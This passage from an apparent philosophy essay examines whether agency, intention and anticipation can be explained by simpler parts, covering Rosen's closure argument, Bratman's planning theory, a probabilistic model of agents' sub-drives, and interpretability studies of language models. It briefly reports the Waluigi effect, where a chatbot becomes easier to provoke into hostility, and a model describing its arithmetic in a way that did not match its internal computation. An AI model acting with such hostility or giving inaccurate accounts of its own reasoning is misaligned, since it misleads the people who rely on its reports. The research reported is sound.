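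Beni and Friston (2024), in *Carving teleology at its joints*, use a similar distinction to separate kinds of goal-directedness. They describe self-organising systems as reducing surprise, roughly the mismatch between what a system's model predicts and what the system observes. Some systems reduce only the present mismatch. Others also model what would follow from actions they haven't taken, and Beni and Friston ascribe human-like agency only to these. On this view, "you and I can have 'goals', but the weather cannot".

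### Anticipation as the source of content

The forecasting robot's table and Ava's emulator predict something only if their states are about queues and hands. We could use teleosemantics to explain why their states are about these things. Bickhard's *Function, Anticipation, Representation* instead explains representation by a simpler kind of anticipation.

Some bacteria swim on while the sugar around them is increasing and tumble when it is decreasing. Each condition triggers only one action, so there is nothing to choose. An animal that could do several things in the same situation needs states that indicate which of them are currently possible. A frog's visual system might put the frog into a state indicating that it can flick out its tongue and eat. Such an indication can be false, and Bickhard thinks that this is how truth and falsity first arise. The content of the indication is whatever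 must be true for the interaction to succeed. That includes a fly being in the right place, but the frog doesn't need a separate state that stands for the fly.

Bickhard also rejects the view that functions depend on evolutionary history. His example resembles Swampman: a lion that forms by chance and exactly matches a lion in the zoo. The past can affect the future only through the present state, and the two lions are in the same state, so he thinks any difference in function between them would have no effects. Like Barandiaran and Rama, he bases functions on self-maintenance. Even a candle flame helps keep itself going, by melting wax and drawing in fresh air.

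If Bickhard is right, a reductionist can explain content without first explaining what the anticipating states are about. But, as with Millikan's theory, the content of these indications seems to include too much, such as that the frog's tongue works and that no crow is about to attack. It is also hard to see which interaction Ava's belief that Canberra is the capital of Australia would indicate.

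The theory also has an awkward result for robots. A flame or a frog must stay active to continue existing, whereas a delivery robot can sit unused for a year without changing much. Bickhard doesn't count functions that depend on what users or designers want, such as a car's function of carrying passengers. If the robot's forecasts don't help maintain it, then on his account they can be false only by our standards.

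### Rosen's argument that organisms are not machines

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen defined an anticipatory system as one that contains a predictive model of itself or its surroundings and changes its present state according to the model's predictions about a later time. The forecasting robot fits this definition. But in *Life Itself* (1991) Rosen argued that organisms are fundamentally different from machines. If he was right, an organism's predictive model might not be a separate part like the robot's lift table, and no computer could simulate the whole organism. López-Díaz, Sayama and Gershenson (2024) extended systems of Rosen's type to include time and proposed the result as a framework for anticipation.

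The argument uses Aristotle's idea of an efficient cause, which is roughly what makes or does something. *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation* (Mossio, Longo and Stewart, 2009) explains it with the equation *f*(*A*) = *B*. *B* exists both because of *A*, the material, and because of *f*, which turns *A* into *B*. In a cell, *A* might be food, *f* the enzymes that process it, and *B* the resulting chemicals.

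Enzymes wear out, so something has to make new ones from *B*. Call it Φ. But Φ wears out too. If a further part made Φ, another part would have to make that one, and so on for ever. Rosen avoided this regress by giving *f* a second job:

*f*(*A*) = *B*

Φ(*B*) = *f*

*f*(*B*) = Φ

Now everything except the food has a maker inside the system. Rosen called such a system closed to efficient causation. *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life* (Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues, 2010) explains that, in biological terms, an organism has to make all the catalysts it needs, and reports that this part of Rosen's view is uncontroversial. The delivery robot is not closed in this way, because its motors come from a factory.

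Chu and Ho, in *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life*, reconstruct the rest of the argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. An organism is closed to efficient causation, and *f* does two jobs in it.
2. A machine is the sum of its parts, and a complete list of their states describes it completely.
3. In a machine, each job belongs to a part of its own.
4. So if an organism were a machine, *f* would consist of two parts, *f*₁, which makes *B*, and *f*₂, which makes Φ.
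5. Φ would then also need two parts, one to make *f*₁ and one to make *f*₂. But *f*₂ has only one job, so it can't make both parts of Φ. Adding another maker only raises the same problem again, so the system never becomes closed.
6. So an organism is not a machine, and no list of the states of its parts describes it completely.

Rosen held that a computer can simulate only systems that such a list describes completely, and concluded that no computer can simulate an organism. This claim is stronger than organisational holism, which allows for a complete description of the parts and their connections.

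### Machines whose parts have two jobs

Chu and Ho reject step 3. Their example uses a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules, which can work as a computer. Two such grids sit side by side, one running a machine and the other blank. A certain cell in the running grid helps to do the machine's work. If the machine runs in the other grid instead and the first is left blank, the same cell does no work. So even in a machine, the rest of the system determines whether a part has a job and what that job is. Organisms and machines therefore share the property Rosen identified, so it does not distinguish them.

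The same is true of an ordinary computer. The robot's processor helps both to read labels and to plan routes, but it isn't divided into a half for each task. Even if we count the processor running one program as a different part from the processor running another, a factory that makes the one processor has supplied both parts. They don't need separate makers, so step 5 no longer follows.

Rosen's former student A. H. Louie declared this criticism "null and void". Chu and Ho (2007) answer his objections in *The Localization Hypothesis and Machines*. Louie argued that there could be no counterexample to Rosen's theorem because Rosen had proved it. They reply that a correct counterexample would show that the proof was wrong, and that in any case they had only examined Rosen's own example of a machine. Louie also objected that they defined a mechanism as any system for which two kinds of model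 are equivalent, one that starts from the whole and one that builds it up from parts. According to him, all mechanisms have this property, but not everything with the property is a mechanism. They answer that their argument assumes only that all mechanisms have the property, which he accepts. His remaining objection was that they had drawn Rosen's diagram of a closed system incorrectly, which they deny. They admit that their own argument is not a formal proof, but none of Louie's objections shows that step 3 holds.

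### A closed loop that a computer can run

Mossio and colleagues answer Rosen by constructing a solution. They use the lambda calculus, a notation in which any expression can act as a program, as a program's input or as its output. Rosen's equations need this freedom, because *f* makes things and is also something that Φ makes. Putting the first and third equations into the second gives a single condition:

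*f* = (*f*(*f*(*A*)))(*f*(*A*))

Let *G* be the program that turns any *x* into (*x*(*x*(*A*)))(*x*(*A*)). We then need an *f* for which *G*(*f*) = *f*. Let *W* be the program that applies any *x* to itself and gives the result to *G*, so that *W*(*x*) = *G*(*x*(*x*)). If we apply *W* to itself, we get

*W*(*W*) = *G*(*W*(*W*)),

so *f* = *W*(*W*) meets the condition. *B* is then *f*(*A*), and Φ is *f*(*B*). The same technique also solves a version in which *B* makes Φ.

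A computer that kept working out *W*(*W*) would never finish. Rosen counted a process as simulable only if the computation stops, but the theory of computation routinely deals with programs that don't stop, and a living cell doesn't stop at a final answer either. Mossio and colleagues acknowledge that their solution proves only that solutions exist and doesn't resemble a real metabolism. In *Simulating a Model of Metabolic Closure*, Cornish-Bowden, Piedrafita Fernández and colleagues went further and implemented a simple system of Rosen's type on a computer.

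Mossio and colleagues concede that life is not computable in Rosen's strict sense. Rosen distinguished simulating a system from modelling it, and he required a model to have the same structure of efficient causes as the system. When a computer simulates a cell, the simulated enzymes are data, and only the hardware, which the program doesn't build, really makes anything. Mossio and colleagues add that life may have features besides closure that no computer can reproduce.

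Despite this concession, we can explain anticipation by simple parts. Although a simulated enzyme digests nothing, a computer's prediction is still a prediction. Engineers can build all three robots from mindless parts. Chess programs have long chosen moves by calculating what would follow, and some language models select a rhyming word before writing the line that leads to it. These systems anticipate in the senses that the three robots illustrate, provided their states are about something.

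To rule out a similar explanation of how living things anticipate, Rosen would need to show that anticipation requires closure. His own definition of anticipation counts against this, because the forecasting robot meets it without making any of its parts. He could say that organisms also anticipate in some richer sense, perhaps because their survival depends on what they predict. He would then need an argument, independent of step 3, that closed systems can't be machines. Even a proof that no computer can simulate an organism would not be enough, because an explanation doesn't have to run on a computer. If biologists found out how the molecules in a cell make and replace one another, they would have explained how the cell keeps itself going, even if no program could simulate it.

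## Intention and the competing goals inside one agent

The forecasting robot can predict that leaving at 11.15 would get the parcel to Room 12 by noon, and that staying in the depot until 12.30 would fill its battery. If it has both goals, its forecasts are not enough for it to act, because it also has to settle on one option and keep to it. Philosophers disagree about whether settling on something is more than wanting it and expecting to do it. If it is more than that, a reductionist has to explain how parts with goals of their own can make up an agent that intends anything.

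### How intending differs from wanting

Suppose Ava wants to play basketball and finish an essay today, but knows she can't do both. It isn't irrational for her to want both, but it would be irrational to intend both. The philosopher Michael Bratman uses a similar example in *Two Faces of Intention* (1984). He opposes the view that intending something is just having certain desires and beliefs, and holds that intentions are typically parts of plans.

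The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) describes the features of intention in Bratman's theory. Intentions involve commitment, so if Ava intends to finish the essay, she will work on it when the time comes unless she changes her mind or something stops her. Even her strongest desire, by contrast, may be only one of the things she weighs. Intentions are also stable, and people don't reconsider them without some reason, while a desire for basketball can change with the weather. A person's intentions should be consistent with one another and with her beliefs. They should also be means-end coherent, so if Ava intends to finish the essay and believes that this requires going to the library, she should intend to go or give up the essay. If she only wants to finish it, she needn't plan anything.

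Bratman thinks these demands make sense because plans let us decide in advance and coordinate with each other. Ava can decide on Monday what to do on Friday, when she may be too busy to think. If Ben has agreed to collect her from the library at five, he can arrange his own afternoon around that.

Davidson came to identify an intention with an unconditional judgement that the action is desirable. Bratman objected that people can choose between options they judge equally good. If the lift and the ramp are equally good ways to Room 12, someone can still decide on the ramp. If an intention were instead a judgement that the action is no worse than the others, a person could intend both to take the lift and to take the ramp.

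A goal can guide what someone does without being an intention. Bratman imagines someone playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target with a missile in each. The player knows that the games are linked so that both shut down if both missiles are about to hit. Suppose each missile has a 20 per cent chance of being on course. Playing one game gives a 20 per cent chance of a hit, but playing both gives 2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 32 per cent, so it is reasonable to try both. If the player intended to hit one target, then by symmetry the player would also intend to hit the other, and the two intentions would be inconsistent. Bratman concludes that the player does not intend to hit either target, although a player who hits one this way does so intentionally.

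Hugh McCann objected that Bratman's solution requires too many states that resemble intention. One could say instead that the player intends both hits and that a good reason can outweigh the demand for consistency. Inconsistent intentions would still normally need such an excuse, unlike inconsistent desires.

Castelfranchi instead treats an intention as a kind of goal, not a separate kind of state. It is a goal that the agent has judged possible, chosen over conflicting goals, and made consistent with its other intentions, and for which it has made a plan or decided to make one. This disagreement matters less than it seems for decomposing an agent, because on either view the parts have to give some goals a role that other goals don't have.

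Other philosophers, including Joseph Raz and Niko Kolodny, doubt that the demands exist. They argue that there are only reasons to act in one way or another, and no further requirement that intentions fit together. Bratman can't simply reply that having an intention is an extra reason to carry it out, because then a foolish decision could help to justify itself. But whether or not the demands have any authority, people's plans do mostly fit together, and any account that breaks an agent into simpler parts has to explain how.

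### Parts that keep plans consistent

Whether an intention is consistent depends on the agent's other intentions. The robot can intend to be at Room 12 at noon, or intend to be at Room 14 at noon, but it cannot consistently intend both. A part that handled only one of these intentions could not detect the conflict.

*Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes a set of parts that could together meet the demands. Under this design, the robot keeps its plans in a shared store, which currently contains a trip to Room 12 from 11.15 to noon. A means-end reasoner looks for gaps in the plans and proposes ways to fill them, such as taking the lift or the ramp. An opportunity analyser proposes new options when something changes, such as when a charging dock becomes free.

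Each proposal then goes through a compatibility filter, which rejects charging from 11.40 to noon because it overlaps with the trip, but passes charging from 11.00 to 11.10. A deliberation process weighs the options that pass and adds the one it chooses to the store. Meanwhile, a filter override checks each proposal against a list of special conditions, such as a battery level below 5 per cent. If a proposal meets one, the deliberation process compares it with the existing plan even if the filter has rejected it.

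The filter makes the robot's plans consistent and the means-end reasoner makes them coherent. How stable the plans are depends on the override. If it is too sensitive, the robot will constantly reconsider its plans, and if it isn't sensitive enough, the robot will carry on when it should stop. The filter will sometimes reject an option the robot would have chosen after deliberating. Bratman and colleagues accept this because deliberation takes time, during which the world can change.

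None of these parts has to intend anything. The filter, for example, could work largely by comparing the start and end times of activities. But the deliberation process weighs options, which is a large part of what we wanted to explain. The design is a high-level specification, so this process is a homunculus that still needs breaking down into simpler parts. The parts also have different tasks rather than rival goals. People often seem to have conflicting desires, and the design doesn't explain how a single decision results from them.

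### Goals as probability distributions

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) gives a mathematical theory of agents whose parts have different goals. It represents an agent by the probabilities the agent gives to possible outcomes. This follows active inference, in which agents act to bring about what they predict, so a high probability means the agent favours the outcome. The agent's welfare from an outcome is the logarithm of the probability it gave to that outcome. Lee and colleagues choose the logarithm because neural networks are usually trained to maximise the log probability of the training data.

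The group's probabilities are a weighted geometric average of its members' probabilities:

*P*(*o*) = *P*₁(*o*)^*β*₁ × … × *P*ₙ(*o*)^*β*ₙ / *Z*

Here *o* is an outcome, the weights *β* add up to 1, and *Z* makes the group's probabilities add up to 1. The formula averages the members' log probabilities using these weights, then converts the result back into probabilities. A member can nearly veto an outcome by giving it almost no probability.

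A member benefits from the group if its expected welfare is higher under the group's probabilities than under its own:

gain = Σ *P*(*o*) ln *P*ᵢ(*o*) − Σ *P*ᵢ(*o*) ln *P*ᵢ(*o*)

Suppose that Ava has a drive for exercise and a drive for comfort, with equal weights, and that she has three ways to spend Saturday morning:

| | Gym | Cake on the sofa | Walk to a café |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise drive | 0.3999 | 0.0001 | 0.6 |
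| Comfort drive | 0.0001 | 0.3999 | 0.6 |
| Ava | 0.0103 | 0.0103 | 0.9794 |

To get the last row, we take the square root of 0.3999 × 0.0001, which is about 0.0063, for both the gym and the sofa. The café's value stays at 0.6. These three numbers add up to about 0.6126, and we divide each by this total to get Ava's probabilities.

The exercise drive's welfare is −0.917 from the gym, −9.210 from the sofa and −0.511 from the café. Its expected welfare is then

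by itself: 0.3999 × (−0.917) + 0.0001 × (−9.210) + 0.6 × (−0.511) ≈ −0.674

in the group: 0.0103 × (−0.917) + 0.0103 × (−9.210) + 0.9794 × (−0.511) ≈ −0.605

so it gains about 0.07. By symmetry, so does the comfort drive.

Both drives gain because both favour the café most. If the exercise drive alone decided, Ava would still go to the gym 40 per cent of the time, which that drive ranks below the café. The comfort drive almost rules out the gym and the exercise drive almost rules out the sofa, so together they send her to the café about 98 per cent of the time. For the exercise drive, the greater chance of the café outweighs the 1 per cent chance of the sofa.

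The word "gain" may overstate how much the comfort drive helps. The exercise drive would do even better without it, with a welfare of −0.511, if it sent Ava to the café every time. The theory rules this out because a drive's probabilities define its preferences. So the comfort drive helps partly by correcting a wastefulness that the theory builds into the exercise drive.

### When every member can gain

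The result depends on how the members combine. If we take the plain average of the two drives' probabilities instead, Ava goes to the gym 20 per cent of the time, to the sofa 20 per cent and to the café 60 per cent. This is like tossing a coin each Saturday to decide which drive is in charge. Each drive now loses about 1.66, because the outcome it nearly rules out happens one time in five. Lee and colleagues prove that with plain averaging, no member can gain without another losing. Roughly, the average of several different distributions is more spread out than the members are on average, so they can't all get more of what they favour.

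It is also impossible with only two outcomes, even with geometric averaging. If a member gives the first outcome probability *x*ᵢ and the group gives it *x*, then the member's gain is

(*x* − *x*ᵢ) ln(*x*ᵢ / (1 − *x*ᵢ)).

Suppose the café is closed, and two drives give the gym probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. With equal weights, the group gives it about 0.786. The first drive gains 0.075, but the second loses 0.25. The group's probability always lies between those of its members, so the member with the strongest preference gets less of what it favours. If the two drives favour opposite outcomes, both lose.

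Lee and colleagues show that when there are three or more outcomes, there are groups of any size in which every member gains under any weights that don't all go to one member. But some sets of members are so incompatible that at least one loses under any weights. Splitting an agent into parts that are almost copies of it also can't produce a group in which everyone gains.

A member can gain from joining a group while one of its own parts loses. Suppose the exercise drive consists of a drive for weight training and a drive for fresh air, in equal shares. The weight-training drive gives the gym, sofa and café probabilities of about 0.869, 0.0002 and 0.130, and the fresh-air drive gives them about 0.062, 0.00002 and 0.938. Their geometric average is the exercise drive's original distribution, so splitting the drive this way doesn't change how Ava behaves. When the exercise drive is grouped with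 the comfort drive, it still gains 0.07, and the fresh-air drive gains about 0.03. But the weight-training drive loses about 1.7, because Ava then hardly ever goes to the gym.

Lee and colleagues prove that in any group where every member gains, a member can be split so that one of its parts loses. Therefore, even if we can explain an agent as a coalition of parts that all benefit, we can't assume that the same explanation applies to each part. Similarly, a merger can benefit a company but not the department it closes.

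### Why behaviour does not reveal the parts

Any agent that gives every outcome some probability can be formed by combining as many different members as we like. For two equally weighted members, we can prove this by giving the first almost any distribution *Q* and the second a distribution proportional to *P*²/*Q*, where *P* is the agent's own distribution. Their geometric average is then *P*, because *Q* cancels out.

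For example, one drive could give the gym a probability of 0.98 and the other two outcomes 0.01 each, while a second drive gives the café about 0.9999. Combined, they produce exactly the same probabilities for Ava as before. Someone who watched her every Saturday for the rest of her life could not tell from her choices whether she had these two extreme drives or an exercise drive and a comfort drive.

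Requiring every real part to gain could rule out the fanatics, since the gym drive loses heavily in this group, but it would still leave infinitely many possibilities. A member's gain changes smoothly with its probabilities, so we can alter the exercise drive slightly, alter the comfort drive to compensate, and still have two drives that gain and together produce the same behaviour.

Lee and colleagues apply their theory to the Waluigi effect, in which a chatbot becomes easier to provoke into hostility after its developers train it to be helpful. If training gives more weight to a helpful component but barely changes the chatbot's overall behaviour, either a component that pulls the other way must gain weight to offset the change, or one that pulls the same way must lose weight. This is true of any components that combine to give the right probabilities. Lee and colleagues say that the components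 need not be circuits or personas that anyone could identify inside the model, and that "persona" is only a heuristic name.

The theory alone therefore can't be a decomposition. To show that Ava really has a comfort drive, we would need evidence from inside her, such as a brain process that we could weaken to make her more likely to go to the gym.

### Preference without a plan

Even if we found the right drives, the theory would describe what Ava prefers rather than what she intends. It uses the same number for how likely an outcome is and how much the agent favours it. If the delivery robot assigns a 90 per cent probability to a queue at 11.30, it thereby favours a queue. This removes the distinction between belief and desire that the umbrella example relied on.

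Some of Lee and colleagues' results do not hold in the more general version they begin with, where welfare is separate from probability. Suppose that one drive expects the gym but prefers the sofa, and another expects the sofa but prefers the gym. If the group gives each outcome a probability of one half, both drives gain, even though there are only two outcomes. So the impossibility result for two outcomes depends on treating predictions as preferences.

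The theory also describes an agent at one moment, so it doesn't explain why intentions are stable. Suppose the robot gives the lift and the ramp a probability of one half each and chooses again every ten seconds. It will keep turning round in the corridor. If it intended to take the ramp, it would choose once and keep going. We could add an internal state that records the first choice and changes the later probabilities, and Lee and colleagues allow for such a state. But the record would then make the robot persist, and the rule for combining drives doesn't explain how the robot acquires that record or when it should discard it.

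The theory also does not explain how an agent's intentions stay consistent. It defines outcomes as mutually exclusive, so it cannot represent an agent that intends two incompatible things, or one that notices the conflict and drops one of the intentions.

The theory may still be useful for the deliberation process that Bratman and colleagues left unexplained. Several parts could each score every option that passes the filter, and another part could add the weighted scores and pick the option with the highest total. These tasks need only arithmetic. The winning option would then go into the store of plans, where the filter and the means-end reasoner would give it the role of an intention.

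### What makes the parts one agent

We can apply the formula for combining drives to any collection of agents. Ava's comfort drive and a stranger's exercise drive also have a geometric average, but they don't form a single agent. What do Ava's own drives have in common that these two lack?

In *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* (2023), Richard Watson, who works on biology and computer science, argues that a system can have more agency than the sum of its parts. He measures this by how well the system resolves what he calls frustrations between the parts. This requires delayed gratification, or accepting a short-term loss for a long-term gain. Suppose it is raining and Ava is on the sofa. Going outside will at first make her less comfortable and, because she has to wait for the bus, give her no more exercise. If each drive responded only to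 immediate improvements, she would stay on the sofa and never reach the café.

The system itself, and not just its designer, has to be able to resolve these conflicts. Watson suggests that it can if it learns by changing the relationships between its parts, without any reward signal for the whole. If a few wet walks changed how Ava's drives affect each other, so that discomfort outdoors no longer stopped her, neither drive alone would contain what she had learned. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* similarly proposes that stress binds parts together, because a part in poor conditions sends out signals that disturb its neighbours until they help to improve those conditions.

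Some biologists think the concept of agency adds nothing here. *Biological agency* argues that the concept has no empirical support as a guide to research, and that feedback mechanisms shaped by natural selection explain the same phenomena better. It mainly disputes the claim that physiology, development and natural selection can't explain agency. Watson doesn't make that claim, since he accepts that what the whole does depends on its parts and their current organisation. His view, a form of organisational holism, is compatible with explanatory reduction.

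On another view, whether something is one agent depends on how its parts affect one another, so its behaviour can't show this. Albantakis (2017) defends this view in *A Tale of Two Animats* with an experiment on simulated creatures called animats. Each animat lived in a small grid world where blocks fell one at a time, drifting left or right. It could move sideways one step at a time, and had to catch blocks of size 1 and avoid blocks of size 3. Its brain was a network of at most eight on-off elements: two sensors, two motors and four in between. The networks started with no connections. In each generation, the animats that handled the most blocks correctly had more offspring, with random mutations.

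Albantakis and her colleagues ran this 50 times, for 60,000 generations each time. In 13 runs, animats evolved that never made a mistake. Six of the 13 had feedback connections, but others had purely feedforward brains, in which signals pass from the sensors to the motors and never return to an earlier element. When the researchers made the task harder, so that animats had to catch sizes 3 and 6 and avoid sizes 4 and 5, they evolved more integrated brains.

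Albantakis argues that an observer who says a perfect animat is trying to catch small blocks is describing the rule the researchers used for selection, and may not be describing anything that matters to the animat. Two elements between the sensors and the motors were enough for a perfect score, so an animat could succeed with little capacity to represent a goal. In a similar task, even animats with ten such elements carried only about 0.6 bits of information about the blocks beyond what their sensors supplied at that moment.

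Albantakis thinks a system can have goals of its own only if it is integrated. She measures integration by Φ (phi), from integrated information theory, which is mainly a theory of consciousness. Calculating Φ involves working out how much the present state of each part of a system limits the possible past and future states of the others. Φ is roughly the information that would be lost by cutting the system in two at its weakest point. In a feedforward brain, at least one part is not affected by the rest, so Φ is zero. In one of the perfect animats with feedback, two elements affect each other, so Φ is above zero and they form a small unit of their own. Albantakis doesn't think this is enough for a goal. She thinks intrinsic goals would need far more mechanisms, and leaves open what kind of structure they require.

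The main objection to using Φ in this way starts from her concession that a feedforward network with enough elements and time could do any task. Suppose one robot stores its plan to leave at noon in two switches that keep each other on. Another stores the same plan as a signal that moves along a chain of switches, one each minute, for an hour. Only the first robot has feedback, so only the first has a Φ above zero. Yet for that hour, both robots keep to the plan equally well, reject the same conflicting options and leave at the same time. If only the first has the goal of leaving at noon, then having a goal makes no difference to what a robot does.

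Albantakis could accept this, because she thinks what a system is matters, not what it does. She also points out that integrated brains need fewer elements and connections for complex tasks, which may be why evolution favours them. The second robot's chain would have to be twice as long to store a plan for two hours. This efficiency is a good reason to expect feedback in animals that make plans, but it doesn't show that an intention requires feedback. Bratman's marks concern what a plan does, and the two robots are alike by those marks.

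On Watson's account, two animats that deal equally well with every block would also seem to count as alike. But the account measures how much agency a system has, and a beehive or a good orchestra might score highly without anyone supposing that it intends things as its members do.

The demand for consistency may offer a better way to draw the boundary. Ava makes a mistake if she intends to be both at the gym and on a sofa at noon, but not if she intends one and a stranger intends the other. Her intentions belong to one agent partly because a conflict between them is a fault she has reason to correct. In the design by Bratman and colleagues, the shared store and the filter apply this demand. The robot's goals of delivering parcels and charging its battery can belong to one planner because every proposal, whichever goal it serves, has to fit the same set of plans. If each goal had its own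 store and filter, and the two competed for control of the wheels, each goal's plans might be internally consistent, but the robot would not yet have settled on anything.

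## What is found when a language model is taken apart

The delivery robot is easy to decompose because its engineers gave each part a task, but nobody assigns tasks to the parts of a large language model. Training sets the model's billions of adjustable numbers, or parameters, and even its developers don't know in advance how it will produce text. But they can read every number in the finished network, change some of them and run the same input again, which nobody can do with a brain. Language models are therefore a good test of whether decomposition works on a capable system whose parts nobody planned. Gessell and De Brigard warn that the brain's structures may not match the tasks we find by analysing mental abilities, which is a reason to expect trouble decomposing language models too.

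### Tracing a computation

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which passes through a series of layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block of artificial neurons processes the information at each token separately. Both add their results to the list instead of replacing it. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's list to calculate the probability of each possible next token. It outputs one token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

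Single neurons are poor units for explaining a model because each one usually responds to several unrelated things, apparently because the network represents more concepts than it has neurons. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training a second network to reproduce the outputs of the neuron blocks. Few of the second network's units are active at any time, and many respond to one recognisable thing, such as mentions of Texas. Each unit corresponds to a pattern of activity in the original model, and researchers call this pattern a feature. They label each feature by reading the texts in which it is most active.

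An attribution graph shows which features were active on one input and how much each contributed to the others. A feature's contribution to a later feature is its own activity multiplied by the strength of the connection, and the later feature's total input is the sum of these contributions. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and a connection of strength 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, while a "capital city" feature has an activity of 3 and a connection of strength 1 to it. Together they contribute 4 × 0.5 + 3 × 1 = 5. If "say Austin" becomes active at a total of 4 or more, it is active here. Switching "Texas" off lowers the total to 3, which leaves "say Austin" inactive.

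Even a short text can produce a graph with millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues typically cut the number of features and other nodes to a tenth, which loses about 20 per cent of the behaviour the graph explains. The second network is also an imperfect copy. For a small test model, the copy's most probable next token matched the original's on only half of a varied set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones. The researchers therefore add correction terms for each input, which they can't interpret. They also take the attention patterns as given, so a graph shows what information the attention heads moved but not why.

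A graph is therefore only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers strengthen or weaken a feature in that model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. When they asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The graph showed two routes from Dallas to Austin, one through Texas and one direct. When they replaced the Texas features with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which showed that it was using the intermediate step.

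These tests are somewhat heavy-handed. To inhibit a feature, Lindsey and colleagues usually pushed its activity below zero instead of just switching it off. They also report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published cases are successes.

### A diagnosis in steps

In one of these cases, Lindsey and colleagues described to the model a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant. She had severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. They then asked which one other symptom the model would ask about. Its most probable answers were visual disturbances and protein in the urine. Both are signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that the description did not name.

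In the graph, features for the patient's condition activated features for pre-eclampsia, which activated features for its other symptoms. Pregnancy contributed most to the pre-eclampsia features, followed by blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were also active. When the researchers inhibited the pre-eclampsia features, the features for its symptoms became inactive, and the model's most probable answer changed to decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder and bile duct disorders.

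This is close to what we would hope to find using Dennett's method. The answer depends on an interpretation of the symptoms, but no single feature interprets the symptoms and makes the diagnosis. Each feature only adds up its inputs and passes on a number if the total is high enough.

The experiment doesn't explain why the features are about pre-eclampsia. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the internal state that carries a content, called the vehicle, from the content itself. Inhibiting a feature shows what the vehicle does in the network, but not whether it is about a disease or only about the texts in which people discuss one. For that we would still need a theory such as teleosemantics, and the dispute over whether training connects a model's states to the world or only to words applies here too.

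Other cases were less clear. For a breathless man with swollen ankles, the model suggested asking about chest pain, which would help a doctor distinguish heart failure from a blocked artery. But the features for a blocked artery received only weak input from any of his symptoms, and Lindsey and colleagues could not tell whether the model was comparing the two diagnoses.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

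Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Lindsey and colleagues had expected the model, which produces one token at a time, to write most of the line before looking for a rhyme. The "rabbit" features also helped to produce the word "like" in the middle of the line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

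Lindsey and colleagues then took 25 other poems and activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. In 70 per cent of cases the next line ended with the chosen word, and the model usually led up to it sensibly. For example, after a first line about moonlight it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green." Activating the features at other points in the couplet had no effect. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they investigated, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their method missed some plans.

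The habit robot avoids a queue by starting early, but nothing inside it represents the queue. When the language model writes the couplet, a state representing the last word forms before the model chooses the earlier words, and influences that choice. This fits Castelfranchi's description of a goal, at least in that a representation of the result guides the steps towards it.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) count a model as planning only if it has a representation of a later word that causes the model to produce both that word and earlier words that fit it. In their simplest test, the model has to supply the word after "Someone who handles financial records is". A model that is going to write "accountant" must first write "an", although "a" is much more common in English.

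Researchers tested five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always chose "a", and only the largest reliably chose "an" where it was right. Setting the largest model's "accountant" features to zero made "an" less likely. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters often failed, but multiplying the activity of their features for the planned word by five made them much more likely to get "an" right. These models therefore had a part that could choose the right article but was often too weak to determine the output. In couplets, even the larger Qwen models often found a rhyme but seldom planned far ahead.

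A model can also contain a representation of the future that doesn't affect its output. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) studied couplets in three families of open models with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, they could predict the coming rhyme from the model's state at the line break. When they replaced that state with one from a couplet with a different rhyme, the rhyme changed in up to 63 per cent of attempts in Gemma-3-27B, but almost never in the other two models. Those two relied on the last word of the first line while writing the second. Their state at the line break was like the lamp on the robot's case, which indicated an intention without affecting what the robot did.

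### Two routes to one sum

Lindsey and colleagues found two main paths in the graph of how Claude 3.5 Haiku works out 36 + 59. One estimates the size of the answer by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the two paths give 95 without adding the digits from right to left, as children learn to do.

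Neither path can add two-digit numbers by itself, but if the first narrows the answer to ten consecutive numbers, the final digit, 5, identifies the right one. This division meets the conditions for a useful decomposition, because each path's task is simpler than the whole model's and of a different type. Dividing up the method taught in school would not have revealed these two paths. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, as taught in school. The graph for that conversation showed the same two paths as before, so the model's description did not match the parts it had used.

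The model also uses the last-digit feature outside arithmetic. For example, the feature was active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model could predict the year, 1995, by adding the volume number to 1959, when volume 0 would have appeared. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the model predicted 1998.

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, found a part with an even wider use in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They asked it questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers turn 14 into February. It does this rather than count six places round a circle, even though it represents the months as positions on one. The same 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 per cent of the neurons in that layer, contribute to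 sums of ordinary numbers, months, weekdays and hours.

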